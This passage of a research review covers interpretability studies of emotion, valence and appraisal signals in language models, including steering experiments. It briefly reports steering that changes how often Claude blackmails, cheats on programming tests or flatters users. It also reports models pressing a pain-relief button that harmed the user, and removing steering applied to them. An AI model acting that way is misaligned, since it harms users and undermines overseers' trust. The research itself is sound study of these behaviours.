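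So the information is present before anyone asks the model to compare, but it is less certain what kind of information it is. A probe could get most of its accuracy from recognising that a conversation contains insults. Gilg and colleagues tested this descriptive explanation by changing personas. Williams notes that Ren and colleagues didn't steer along the probe's direction, so their result passes the reading test, but the intervention test remains to be done.

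The choices also mix liking with success, because the assistant usually does a good job in friendly creative sessions, and users in hostile ones often say that it has failed. Conversations in which a rude user gets a perfect answer, or a kind user gets a useless one, would show whether the scores follow liking or success.

### Testing for goal relevance

None of these signals measures goal relevance. For each signal, the table gives the closest match and the reason the signal can't show how much an event matters.

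| Study | Closest to | Why it doesn't measure importance |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Congruence, for an outcome reached or about to be reached | Han doesn't know whether a larger reward gives a larger reading |
| Jiang and colleagues | Congruence, as expected success | Every success in the game counts as +1 and every failure as −1 |
| Gilg and colleagues | Preference between tasks | The scores have no natural zero, so a low one could mean dull or repellent |
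| Ren and colleagues | Preference in hindsight | There is a zero point, but distance from it measures strength of liking, not bearing on a goal |

Other work has the same gap. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that a history of rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing, but rejection changes whether things go well without changing how much they matter.

A test of relevance has to vary importance separately from success. Suppose a website's login and search pages are both broken. The user asks the assistant to repair the login page and mentions that a colleague is handling search. An automatic check of one of the pages then passes or fails, which gives four cases. The invented readings below show how three kinds of signal would respond to them.

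| Report | Success only | Success scaled by importance | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login page works | +5 | +8 | 8 |
| Login page fails | −5 | −8 | 8 |
| Search page works | +5 | +2 | 2 |
| Search page fails | −5 | −2 | 2 |

To find a relevance signal, researchers would average over success and failure and compare the pages:

relevance effect = ½(login works + login fails) − ½(search works + search fails)

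This gives 0 for both success signals and 6 for the relevance signal. A second calculation separates the two success signals:

scaling effect = (login works − login fails) − (search works − search fails)

It gives 0 for the signal that ignores importance and 12 for the signal that grows with importance. A model with the second signal would have some information about relevance, but only as the size of a success or failure, whereas a student can know that a letter from the medical school matters before opening it.

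This design makes it easy to control for wording. In half of the runs, the user would ask for the search page instead, so each report would be relevant half the time with its wording unchanged. Mentioning both pages in the request would help rule out a signal that only detects whether a page has come up before. Researchers could then vary how important the fault is, for instance by saying that it locks out every customer or only one tester.

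The relevance signal should also affect behaviour differently from the success axis. Raising relevance on a report about the search page should make the assistant more likely to look into it, whether the news is good or bad, but no more confident that the login page works. If confidence rises too, the researchers have probably found another version of the success axis.

None of the four studies in the table ran this comparison, but the maze data allow a rough first look. The ruler and the card index both matter to the outcome, while a step on the path costs almost nothing. A relevance signal would therefore put the two important symbols on one side and the path on the other:

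maze relevance = ½(ruler average + card index average) − path average

If the path average lay exactly on the line between the other two, this difference would contain nothing beyond the success axis. Han says that the path average lies between them but that the three form "more of a triangle than a straight line". Something else therefore distinguishes the path from both important symbols, though it may only be that a receipt is a different emoji. Averaging over models trained with the symbols in different roles would cancel out the effect of the emoji, provided each emoji served as the path equally often.

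## Emotion vectors and valence in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Since emotions imply appraisals, a model's internal signals for emotions are a reasonable place to look for appraisals. In the most detailed study of these signals, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was one of Anthropic's leading models at the time and far more capable than the small open models in the appraisal experiments. The vectors differ mainly in valence. They respond to what a situation means as well as to its wording, and they influence what the model says it prefers. But the study doesn't test whether the model represents agency, control or blame separately from the emotions that imply them.

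### From stories to vectors

The researchers chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a tenant getting an eviction notice or a student getting a much lower grade than expected. For each pair, Claude wrote 12 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the feeling through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

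The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its hidden states over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion they computed

raw vector d = average hidden state on stories about that emotion − average over all the emotions

The subtraction removes what all the stories share. It also removes most of the effect of topic, because the stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics.

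The raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on dialogues without emotional content and computed the principal components of its hidden states, which are the directions along which they vary most. They took enough components, p₁ to p_K, to cover half of the variation, and removed them from each raw vector:

emotion vector v = d − [(d · p₁)p₁ + … + (d · p_K)p_K]

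Tak and colleagues used the same kind of projection to separate one appraisal from the others. Here the projection removes only the neutral components, so vectors for related emotions still overlap.

A hidden state's reading for "terrified" is how far it extends along the "terrified" vector. Most of the readings come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. As a basic check, the researchers added each of 12 vectors to the hidden states while Claude completed the sentence "He feels". Each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely.

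### Valence and arousal

Sofroniew and colleagues also computed the principal components of the 171 vectors. The first accounts for 26% of the variation between emotions and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and roughly separates calm, reflective states from intense ones. Psychologists call this property arousal, meaning how activated or excited someone is.

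For 45 of the emotions, the researchers could compare these positions with people's ratings from an earlier study. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

Neither axis is a single appraisal dimension. Valence doesn't separate pleasantness from goal congruence, and arousal isn't one of the usual appraisal dimensions. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, so what distinguishes them must lie mostly outside these two axes. The other 59% of the variation could easily include that difference. When the researchers sorted the full vectors into ten groups, most of the anger words and most of the fear words ended up in different groups.

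Several researchers have repeated the analysis on open models.

| Study | Model | Who wrote the stories | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Six Gemma 2 models | Claude | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Gemma 4 E4B, best layers | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
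| | Gemma 4 E4B, best layers | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| | Apertus 8B, best layers | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| | Apertus 8B, best layers | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The closest replication is Hollowell's (2026) *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new stories and followed every published step on the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B. The first component explained 26.7% of the variation and correlated with valence at 0.72. This model was not trained as an assistant, so a model can learn this layout of emotions from predicting text alone.

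*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) then extended the work to three sizes of Gemma 2, each before and after finetuning. The emotion representations had the same basic layout in all six models, and finetuning changed it little.

Arousal has replicated less well. In Gemma 2 27B the correlation was 0.67, but only in the late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. The correlation also seems to depend heavily on which model wrote the stories, as the last four rows of the table show. With Gemma's stories instead of Apertus's, it was about twice as high in Gemma 4 E4B and more than twice as high in Apertus 8B, possibly because Gemma's stories contain more cues about intensity.

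The choice of texts may matter more than the choice of model. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* compared how six emotions relate to one another in three models, using stories and images from seven sources. The median similarity was 0.99 between different models given the same source and 0.90 between different sources in the same model, where 1 means identical structure.

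The layout also appears without machine-written stories. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* used Reddit comments that people had written and labelled. The arrangement of emotions matched human ratings of valence and arousal significantly better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral 7B.

The layer at which the first component best correlates with valence also varies between models. In Apertus 8B, the first component had almost no correlation with valence until halfway through the network. In Gemma 4 E4B, the correlation peaked less than 40% of the way through and then fell sharply, although the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little after the peak. A researcher who copied Anthropic's choice of layer would have missed valence in Gemma 4.

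### Vocabulary or situation

Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this geometry surprising, and they expect a simple word-embedding model would show something similar. A word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that tend to occur near it. It can't take account of word order or context, so it can't appraise a situation.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on 709 stories about 12 emotions, which another model wrote from Anthropic's prompt. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' embeddings and computed emotion vectors in the same way. These vectors matched 41% to 51% of the stories on new topics to the right emotion, compared with 8% for guessing. This works despite the ban on emotion words because the stories still use other words associated with each emotion. In one of Claude's stories for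 "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest.

Some of the geometry is also present in a language model's token embeddings, before its layers process them. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the token embeddings of each Gemma 2 model, and their first component already correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51. The correlations with arousal were only 0.12 to 0.18 and not significant. Valence therefore comes partly from word associations, while the model builds most of the arousal axis in its layers.

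In a separate study, *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested whether models need emotional vocabulary to recognize emotion. Keeman wrote 96 short scenes without emotion words. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, and a photo beside a small urn. Keeman gave these scenes and 96 neutral ones to six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

A probe separated the emotional scenes from the neutral ones almost perfectly in every model, using layers in the first 9% to 38% of the network. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed was slightly harder. Scores were between 0.933 and 0.989 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.999 or more for texts that did contain emotion words. The drop was larger in the smallest models.

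Keeman concludes that detecting emotional content and naming the emotion are separate processes. The early detection resembles Scherer's sequence, in which a person checks relevance first. Keeman's probe rejected all 24 detailed but unemotional narratives, so it doesn't merely respond to vivid writing. But the probe detects that something emotional is happening, not that the event matters to a particular person's goals. Showing that the probe tracks goal relevance would require narratives in which the same event happens to someone who cares about it and to someone who doesn't.

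The patching evidence for two processes is weaker. Keeman copied activity from texts with emotion words into runs on the scenes without them. The patches succeeded in all 17 pairs with different emotions and about 88% of the 8 pairs with the same emotion. Keeman takes this to mean that the patch carries a general signal of emotional importance, and that the model then gets the right emotion from the scene. But Keeman defines success as the answer moving towards the emotion of the copied text, so success in all 17 pairs would instead show that the patch carries a specific emotion.

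The set of scenes is also small, with four per combination of emotion and topic. A follow-up dataset, *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), is larger so that researchers can test how models represent particular emotions and their intensity.

### The painkiller test

Anthropic's best evidence that the vectors respond to situations rather than vocabulary comes from prompts that differ only in a number. In one example, a user has taken Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. The "afraid" vector activates more strongly as the dose rises from safe to dangerous levels.

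In a second version, the user says they feel great and all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, so the prompts differ by one digit. In the early layers, the emotion readings do not clearly differ between the two prompts. In the later layers, the "terrified" reading is higher for the larger dose, already while the model is processing the user's message. The difference is largest at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

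The user isn't terrified, so the model can't have got this reading by recognising how the user feels. It has to combine the number with the drug and the fact that the user has already swallowed it. An average of word embeddings couldn't combine them this way. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the reading as the model's "situational assessment", which is close to the definition of an appraisal. Barenholtz says that tests like this one, where a quantity changes but the wording hardly does, are among the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

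Still, "terrified" is an emotion, not an appraisal. The model must have detected that the dose is dangerous before the reading could rise, but the experiment doesn't identify the internal signal for that danger. The danger may affect the reading through appraisals of goal congruence, certainty or control, or through a learned link between overdoses and alarm. Part of the reading may also reflect the worried reply the model is about to write.

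Researchers could distinguish some of these possibilities by varying the same prompt. They could keep the dose at 8,000 milligrams and add that the user is in hospital and has already had the antidote, which changes how controllable the outcome is. They could instead add that a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, which changes who is to blame. If the first change lowers the "terrified" reading and the second raises "angry" without lowering "terrified", the emotion readings depend on distinct judgments about the situation.

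### Whose emotion it is

The terror vector in the painkiller example could represent the user's emotion or the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings differ from those that would suit the reply. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. The vectors' readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with those at the colon after "Assistant" (0.11). The readings at the colon predicted those during the reply much better (0.87) than readings from the user's message did (0.59). So the vectors mostly represent the user's emotion while the model reads the user's message, and the assistant's while it prepares and writes the reply.

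The emotion vectors also respond to which person is being mentioned. If a sentence describes one person as anxious and another as calm, the reading for "calm" rises when a later sentence mentions the calm person. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when it becomes relevant, rather than keep it active throughout.

The researchers had a model write dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, so that they could separate the two sides of a conversation. They found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the emotion of the other speaker. Neither set is specific to the assistant, since the same vectors appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

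The vectors for the other speaker's emotions also partly represent the present speaker's reaction. Steering towards "the other speaker is angry" made Claude apologise, and steering towards "the other speaker is afraid" made it offer reassurance. The vector for an angry other speaker is most similar to the present speaker's vectors for "sorry" (cosine 0.36) and "guilty" (0.34). The model may be representing that it is to blame for the anger, or it may have learned only that people tend to apologise to someone who is angry.

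The researchers then looked for a lasting emotional state that stays active even when a character talks about something else. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or had no occasion to show it. The classifier identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing.

On ordinary documents, however, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of its training dialogues. They don't rule out a lasting emotional state in a form their methods miss. The model might also not need one, because attention lets it look back at earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant.

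The vectors respond to events in the assistant's own work. "Surprised" rose sharply when Claude noticed that a contract the user had mentioned wasn't attached. "Desperate" rose during a coding task when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Both events are relevant to the assistant's task, as a failed test would be.

Sofroniew and colleagues chose these examples from the transcripts with the highest readings, so the examples show what can happen but not how often. The researchers think the model learned these representations in pretraining, to predict how characters behave, and now applies them to the assistant as it would to any other character.

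### Valence and what the model prefers

The preference experiment tests whether the vectors affect Claude's answers about itself. The researchers listed 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to defrauding elderly people, and asked Claude which activity it would prefer in every possible pair. They asked about each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They summarised the choices as Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, with an average of 1,500. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and defrauding elderly people scored 583.

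They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion readings on the words describing the activity. Activities with higher "blissful" readings tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), while those with higher "hostile" readings tended to have lower scores (−0.74).

Much of the correlation for "blissful" comes from the contrast between harmful activities and the rest. In the researchers' list of readings and scores, leaving out the 16 activities they class as unsafe or misaligned reduces the correlation from about 0.7 to about 0.5. Some individual readings also don't match Claude's preferences well. Claude's favourite activity, openly admitting when it might be wrong, has a "blissful" reading near zero (0.004). Boring work has one of the higher readings (0.023), although Claude usually rejects it.

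For the intervention, the researchers split the activities into two halves and steered only one, adding an emotion vector to the hidden states on the words describing those activities. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time over some alternative would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

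Across the 35 emotion vectors tested, those whose readings better predicted preference also changed preference more when used for steering (a correlation of 0.85). This is strong evidence that the vectors can affect choices, and the pattern would be hard to explain as general disruption. Gilg and colleagues found a similar effect when they raised a preference signal on one option.

The size of the effect is less certain because the steering was strong, with each added vector half as long as the typical hidden state. When the researchers asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people under "blissful" steering at a strength of 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about making someone's day brighter. Some of the change in scores may therefore come from Claude losing track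 of what the activity was.

Steering with the "blissful" or "hostile" vector had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although readings of these vectors predicted preference about equally well throughout the model. Tak and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and steering for appraisals in the late layers.

The effect seems to depend mostly on valence. The more positive a language model rated an emotion, the more strongly that emotion's readings correlated with preference (0.76). Calmer emotions also tended to go with preferred activities. A general signal for good and bad would explain most of this without any judgment about who caused something or who could control it. The maze axis must be a different signal, since it hardly overlaps with emotional valence. Steering with emotion vectors also changes how often Claude resorts to blackmail, cheats on programming tests or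 flatters users, which matters for monitoring.

### Agency, control and blame

Sofroniew and colleagues report no vectors for agency, control or blame, but some of their emotion vectors are for words that imply these appraisals. "Guilty", "ashamed" and "remorseful" imply that the person feeling the emotion caused something bad, "angry" and "resentful" usually imply that someone else did, and "trapped" implies a lack of control.

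Claude wrote these implications into the stories. In one story for "guilty", a tenant faces eviction because she kept piling up newspapers after promising her landlord she would clear them. In one for "angry", a tree has crashed through the narrator's roof after a neighbour ignored three requests to trim it. A vector averaged over many such stories probably contains some information about who was at fault. The "guilty" vector raises the probability of "blamed" as well as "guilt", "conscience" and "shame".

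The ten groups of emotions give limited support to this idea. Guilt and anger fall into different groups, as they should if agency matters. But "guilty" is in the same group as "sad", "lonely" and "grief-stricken", and "angry" is with "frustrated" and "grumpy". In appraisal theory, agency separates guilt from sadness. Ten groups are too few to show every distinction among 171 emotions, so the model may still represent this one.

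The prompts the researchers used to check the vectors don't settle the question either. In one, a coworker has taken credit for the user's project, and in another, the user forgot their mother's birthday. As expected, the "angry" reading is high for the first and the "guilty" reading is high for the second, but the events differ in much more than who caused them. The first user also says "I want to scream" and the second says "I feel terrible", so the model doesn't have to infer the emotion from the event alone.

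The stories would allow a better test, because agency varies within a single emotion. In one "angry" story, a woman finds an old letter explaining why she had decided to leave her husband. She rips it up because she stayed for 23 years, so much of her anger is at herself. People could rate who caused the trouble in each "angry" story, and researchers could subtract the average hidden state of the self-caused stories from that of the other-caused ones. Since all the stories are about anger, the resulting direction should mostly represent agency. Researchers could then steer Claude along this direction while it reads "guilty" stories and see whether it calls the character angry.

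## Whether models act on a hidden good or bad state

Anthropic's researchers made Claude favour an activity by adding the "blissful" vector to the words that described it. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) attached a good or bad signal to a meaningless place, then switched the signal off before asking the model where it wanted to go. In five of seven open models, the signal changed the choice even when every word of the conversation stayed the same. But the effect was about as strong when the conversation described somebody else's visit, which makes it doubtful that the model was acting on a state of its own.

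### Two zones with no meaning

To find a direction for valence, Berg and Kaiser had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write short first-person passages about four positive states (contentment, flow, relief and serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). They ran the passages through each model they tested. At the model's middle layer, they subtracted the average hidden state on the negative passages from the average on the positive ones. They then removed the ten directions along which neutral passages varied most, much as Anthropic did for its emotion vectors.

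The result mixes several appraisals. Some passages are about goals. In one "flow" passage, the narrator's code compiles on the first try, and in one "frustration" passage, a login page keeps reloading however carefully the narrator types the password. A "contentment" passage, in which soup simmers and the kitchen smells of thyme, is simply pleasant. Berg and Kaiser treat these appraisals as one quantity, so their experiments can't separate pleasantness from goal congruence.

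Each session uses two arbitrary labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers tell the model six times that it is in each zone, and each time it writes a few sentences about its "present experience". On one zone's turns, they add the valence direction to the model's hidden states at a dose d, from −1 to 1. In OLMo 2 32B, the main model, the vector added at full dose is 30% as long as a typical hidden state. They then switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

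OLMo wrote about birdsong and a babbling brook under positive steering, and about a silence so heavy that "it feels like it's crushing my chest" under negative steering. It later preferred the nicer zone, but anyone who had read the descriptions would have done the same, so the preference doesn't show that OLMo acted on a hidden state.

### What the cache keeps

For every token, the attention part of each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When a later token needs information, the model compares that token's query, a third list, with all the earlier keys. The better a key matches, the more weight its value gets:

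attention output = a₁ · value₁ + a₂ · value₂ + …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the weights. The model saves the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. This store is the key-value cache, or KV cache. It is the model's working record of the conversation, and it can contain things that the words don't. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, got small models to reason step by step with a single edit to the cache.

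Berg and Kaiser steer at the middle layer, which changes the cached keys and values above that layer but not those below it. The changes remain in the cache after the steering stops.

To separate this trace from the words, the researchers gave the model its final question twice. The first time, it had the cache left over from the steered session. The second time, it had a fresh cache, which they made by running the same words through the model without steering. They scored each answer by its choice margin:

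m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

A margin of 0 means that the model is indifferent, and each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of the steered zone by about 2.7. The margin with the fresh cache reflects only the words. The rest of the effect must come from the trace:

hidden effect = m(steered cache) − m(fresh cache)

In OLMo, both parts grew with the dose.

This doesn't fully isolate the trace, because the model wrote the words under steering and might, for instance, favour a zone whose description and trace agree. In a second design, the model therefore wrote all the descriptions with steering off. The researchers then ran the finished text through the model at each dose, steering only on one zone's turns, so the words were the same at every dose. The hidden effect was about as large as before. When they compared the two designs within one experiment, the estimates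 differed detectably in three models, by 11% to 16%.

In one of these sessions, OLMo had described Zone W6 as warm and cosy and Zone H0 as clinical. Without steering, its margin for W6 was 1.78, or odds of about 6 to 1. With a full positive dose on the W6 turns, the margin rose to 3.53, or about 34 to 1. OLMo chose W6 both times, so the trace only strengthened an existing preference. The same increase of 1.75 would give a model with no preference an 85% chance of choosing the steered zone.

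### What the trace does

With fixed text, the hidden effect appeared in OLMo 2 32B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 14B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Qwen3 32B or Gemma 3 27B. With text written under steering, only four of the seven models showed it clearly. Gemma tended to disfavor a steered zone whichever way the researchers steered, and it also reacted strongly to random directions.

The most useful control changed the last question to ask which zone to avoid, and the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. If the trace only made a zone's label more prominent, the model should have named that zone more often whatever the question. Steering with a negative trace could also override a pleasant description and make the model choose the other zone.

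Steering along directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow affected choice less than steering along valence, although most of these directions did change how the model described its surroundings. Most models could still repeat their descriptions word for word after strong steering, so it had not disrupted their recall. The effect of valence on choice remained even when the conversation contained only the zones' labels and empty replies, with no descriptions.

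When the final question mentions a zone, attention may retrieve the cached values from that zone's turns, along with some of the valence direction. Steering would then still affect the choice after it stops. The same mechanism probably explains how Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's choices by steering on the words that described a task. Jiang and colleagues' signal for expected success had no such effect on options, so the valence direction seems to work more like a label on an option than an estimate of how the work is going.

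Retrieving values can't explain all of the effect, however. Berg and Kaiser combined the keys from a steered run with the values from an unsteered one, and vice versa. Values accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3 14B, keys accounted for most of it in Llama 3.1 8B, and both mattered in OLMo. Keys control how much attention a zone's turns receive, so in Llama the trace may mainly change which turns the model attends to.

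### When choices begin to follow the signal

Berg and Kaiser tested published versions of OLMo 2 32B from several stages of training. They gave each version the same conversations, written by the final model, and applied the same steering. The hidden effect was nearly absent in the pretrained version and still small after finetuning on example answers. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. A last stage of reinforcement learning reduced the effect slightly.

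The valence directions computed separately for each version were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.995. Preference training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to choice, much as Han and colleagues found that maze training made use of an existing axis. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the model learns during this stage to associate positive representations with preferred answers.

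But the effect of the words changed in the same way over training. Even descriptions that made one zone sound lovely and the other terrifying barely affected the pretrained version's answers. It may not have treated the final question as a choice, just as the pretrained models in the Knobe experiment may not have been able to use the rating scale. Preference training may have made the hidden signal visible by teaching OLMo to answer questions about what it prefers. A fairer test for a pretrained model would be a story about a traveller that breaks off at "she decided to go back to Zone". If the hidden signal changes how the model completes that sentence, the connection between the signal and the choice exists before preference training.

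### Removing steering

The researchers also let OLMo control its own steering. They told it that they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, but not what it did, and had the model write two replies under steering. Then they cleared the adjustment and offered three tools: one to apply it, one to clear it and one to write a status note. From the second offer onwards, the steering came back unless the model used a tool to change it.

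| Steering | Share of steered turns on which OLMo cleared it |
|---|---|
| Full negative dose | About 35% |
| Half negative dose | About 21% |
| Positive doses | 4% to 5% |
| Random directions | About 7% |

OLMo did not seek out positive steering in the same way. After the full positive dose, it applied the adjustment at the first offer in 13.5% of conversations, more than after random steering (6.5%) but not significantly more than after no steering (10%).

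The removal result is harder to interpret than the choices between zones. OLMo wrote freely under steering, so it may have reacted to the tone of its own replies, and Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that this design doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of the trace. The steering was also active when the model chose, and a push towards distress could make words like "reset" and "clear" more likely even if the model wasn't trying to escape. Researchers could test this by swapping the two tools' functions without telling the model. It should gradually abandon the tool called "reset" if it is trying to end the negative state, but keep using it if it is only responding to the word.

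*The Pain Axis* (Berg, Tagliabue and Dung, 2026) reports a related test with a direction for pain. Qwen 2.5 models that had received extra training and were steered with this direction chose a pain-relief button even when it worsened their next answer or harmed the user. They pressed it again far less often if it had removed the steering, although they weren't told whether it had. This is good evidence that the steering causes the pressing, but weaker evidence that the models press to get relief, because a model would be expected to return to its usual behaviour without the steering anyway.

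### Maya's visit

In the main experiments, the conversation says that the model itself visits the zones. Berg and Kaiser repeated the fixed-text experiment with a visitor called Maya. They steered the model while it processed the passages about her visits, then asked the model where it would go.

The table gives the effect of steering Maya's visits divided by the effect of steering the model's own. If only the model's own visits influenced its choice, the ratio would be 0.

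| | OLMo 2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, asked where to stay or leave | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Separate conversations, asked where it would rather be sent | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Both visitors in one conversation | 0.88 | 0.80 | |

Most of the ratios are close to 1. The steering also changed the models' predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone, about as much as it changed their own choices. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models store the valence as a property of the zone, available to whoever is choosing, rather than as a record of how they themselves felt there.

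This result matters most for appraisal because the same place can suit one visitor and not another. A signal that applies equally to the model, Maya and Sam is closer to a general judgment that the place is good.

The model's own visits did count for somewhat more when both visitors appeared in one conversation. This could be a faint sign of a privileged first-person record, but it could also come from the wording, since both the final question and the turns about the model's own visits address it as "you".

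Another difficulty is that the researchers steer the same model no matter whom the text is about. If the steering did put the model in a bad state, the model would also be in that state while it read about Maya, and might come to avoid the zone for that reason, as someone with a headache might come to dislike a restaurant they were reading about. The ratio would again be close to 1. The predictions about Sam make this less likely, because one's own headache is a poor reason to expect a stranger to avoid the restaurant, but people do sometimes project their feelings onto others.

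Berg's pain direction looks more like a signal about the model itself. Across 25 open models, it responded to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering, while directions for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. But the two kinds of text also tend to differ in wording, since insults to the assistant use "you" and users describing their own pain use "I". If the direction responds just as strongly when one character in a story insults another, it represents someone being attacked, whether or not that is the model.

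### What would count as valence

Williams sets out criteria for counting a signal as functional valence, meaning a state that plays the role of pleasantness or unpleasantness whether or not anything is conscious of it. Williams assessed three earlier studies, by Sofroniew, Ren, Han and their colleagues, and concluded that they meet two thin criteria but don't test most of the four thicker ones. The same criteria apply to Berg and Kaiser's study, which isn't among the three.

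| Criterion | What it requires | Berg and Kaiser's results |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state (thin) | A current state that is positive or negative and varies in strength | Met by the steering, whose sign and dose both matter |
| Triggering conditions (thin) | Events bring the state about predictably, without anyone asking about it | Open, because the researchers impose the state |
| Motivational role (thick) | The state leads to seeking more of the good and less of the bad, including by changing the state itself | Partly met: choices follow it in five models, and OLMo removes negative steering but doesn't seek positive |
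| Common currency (thick) | One scale for comparing very different things | Open, because the only options are two zones |
| Mineness (thick) | The state belongs to the model and is more than a description of someone | Not shown, since Maya's visits count about as much |
| Cognitive biasing (thick) | Moods change attention, memory, judgment and sensitivity to losses | Open |

The experiments make most progress on motivation. Williams notes that none of the three earlier studies tested whether a model acts to change its internal state, as a person with a headache takes a painkiller. OLMo's use of the reset tool is a version of that test. Williams proposes a stricter one, in which the model would choose between three buttons without knowing what they do. One would raise the supposed valence signal, one would lower it and one would do nothing. The model would write nothing between rounds, or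 the researchers would insert fixed text, so that it couldn't judge its state from its own words. If the signal works like valence, the model should return to the button that raises it, particularly when it starts from a negative state.

The zone experiment also bears on the idea that valence could be a learning signal, which Williams considers untested. On this view, valence is the feeling during an unpleasant dinner, which lowers the stored value of the restaurant, and that stored value guides later choices. The steering during a visit fits the role of the feeling quite well, as the trace it leaves fits that of the stored value. Williams suggests testing the idea in Han and colleagues' maze by steering up or down after each move, with no other feedback, and seeing whether the model learns to find the reward. This test would be harder than the zone experiment because the model would have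 to apply what it had learned to new positions in the maze.

### Preference, judgment, belief or role-play

Williams's main objection to the earlier studies is that other kinds of state would explain their results equally well, and most of these alternatives also apply to the zones.

- The trace could be a preference, which makes the model pick a zone without anything having been pleasant or unpleasant.
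- It could be a judgment that the zone is good. A cool-headed chess player can judge a position to be bad without feeling bad, and the results for Maya and Sam fit this reading best.
- It could be a belief about emotions, for example that people feel uneasy in Zone N1. The direction comes from passages about how narrators feel, which makes this plausible.
- The model could be playing a role. Asked about its present experience, OLMo described forests, cities and a racing heart, so it was apparently writing as a traveller, and the choice may have been the traveller's.

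To test for role-play, Williams suggests changing the model's persona and checking whether the supposed valence changes with it. If a philosopher persona responds positively to abstract debate and an estate agent persona doesn't, the responses probably belong to the personas. Williams notes that not everyone would accept this, because some philosophers think that any mental states a language model has belong to its personas.

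Berg and Kaiser don't claim to have ruled all of this out. They say the models meet several of the criteria researchers use to identify valence in animals, but that their data don't show whether the models experience anything. They add that nobody yet knows whether any valence representation belongs only to the model.

A change to the Maya experiment could narrow down the possibilities. The researchers could tell the model that it and Maya are opponents in a game, so a zone that is good for one is bad for the other. They would then add positive steering during Maya's visits to one zone and ask the model where it wants to go and where Maya will go.

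| What the trace means to the model | Its own choice | Its prediction for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| This is a good place | Chooses the zone | Maya chooses the zone |
| This place is good for Maya | Avoids the zone | Maya chooses the zone |
| This place is good for me | Chooses the zone | Maya avoids the zone |

The second row would show that the model tracks whose interests an evaluation concerns. The third would come closest to appraisal in Lazarus's sense, in which people evaluate what a situation means for their own well-being, although a model playing the role of a contestant could produce the same result.

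## Using appraisal signals to monitor and steer models

Choices between imaginary zones are convenient for experiments because they are harmless. Developers also need to know whether internal signals influence behavior that could hurt someone. If they do, developers could monitor the signals for early warnings of harm or change them to prevent it.

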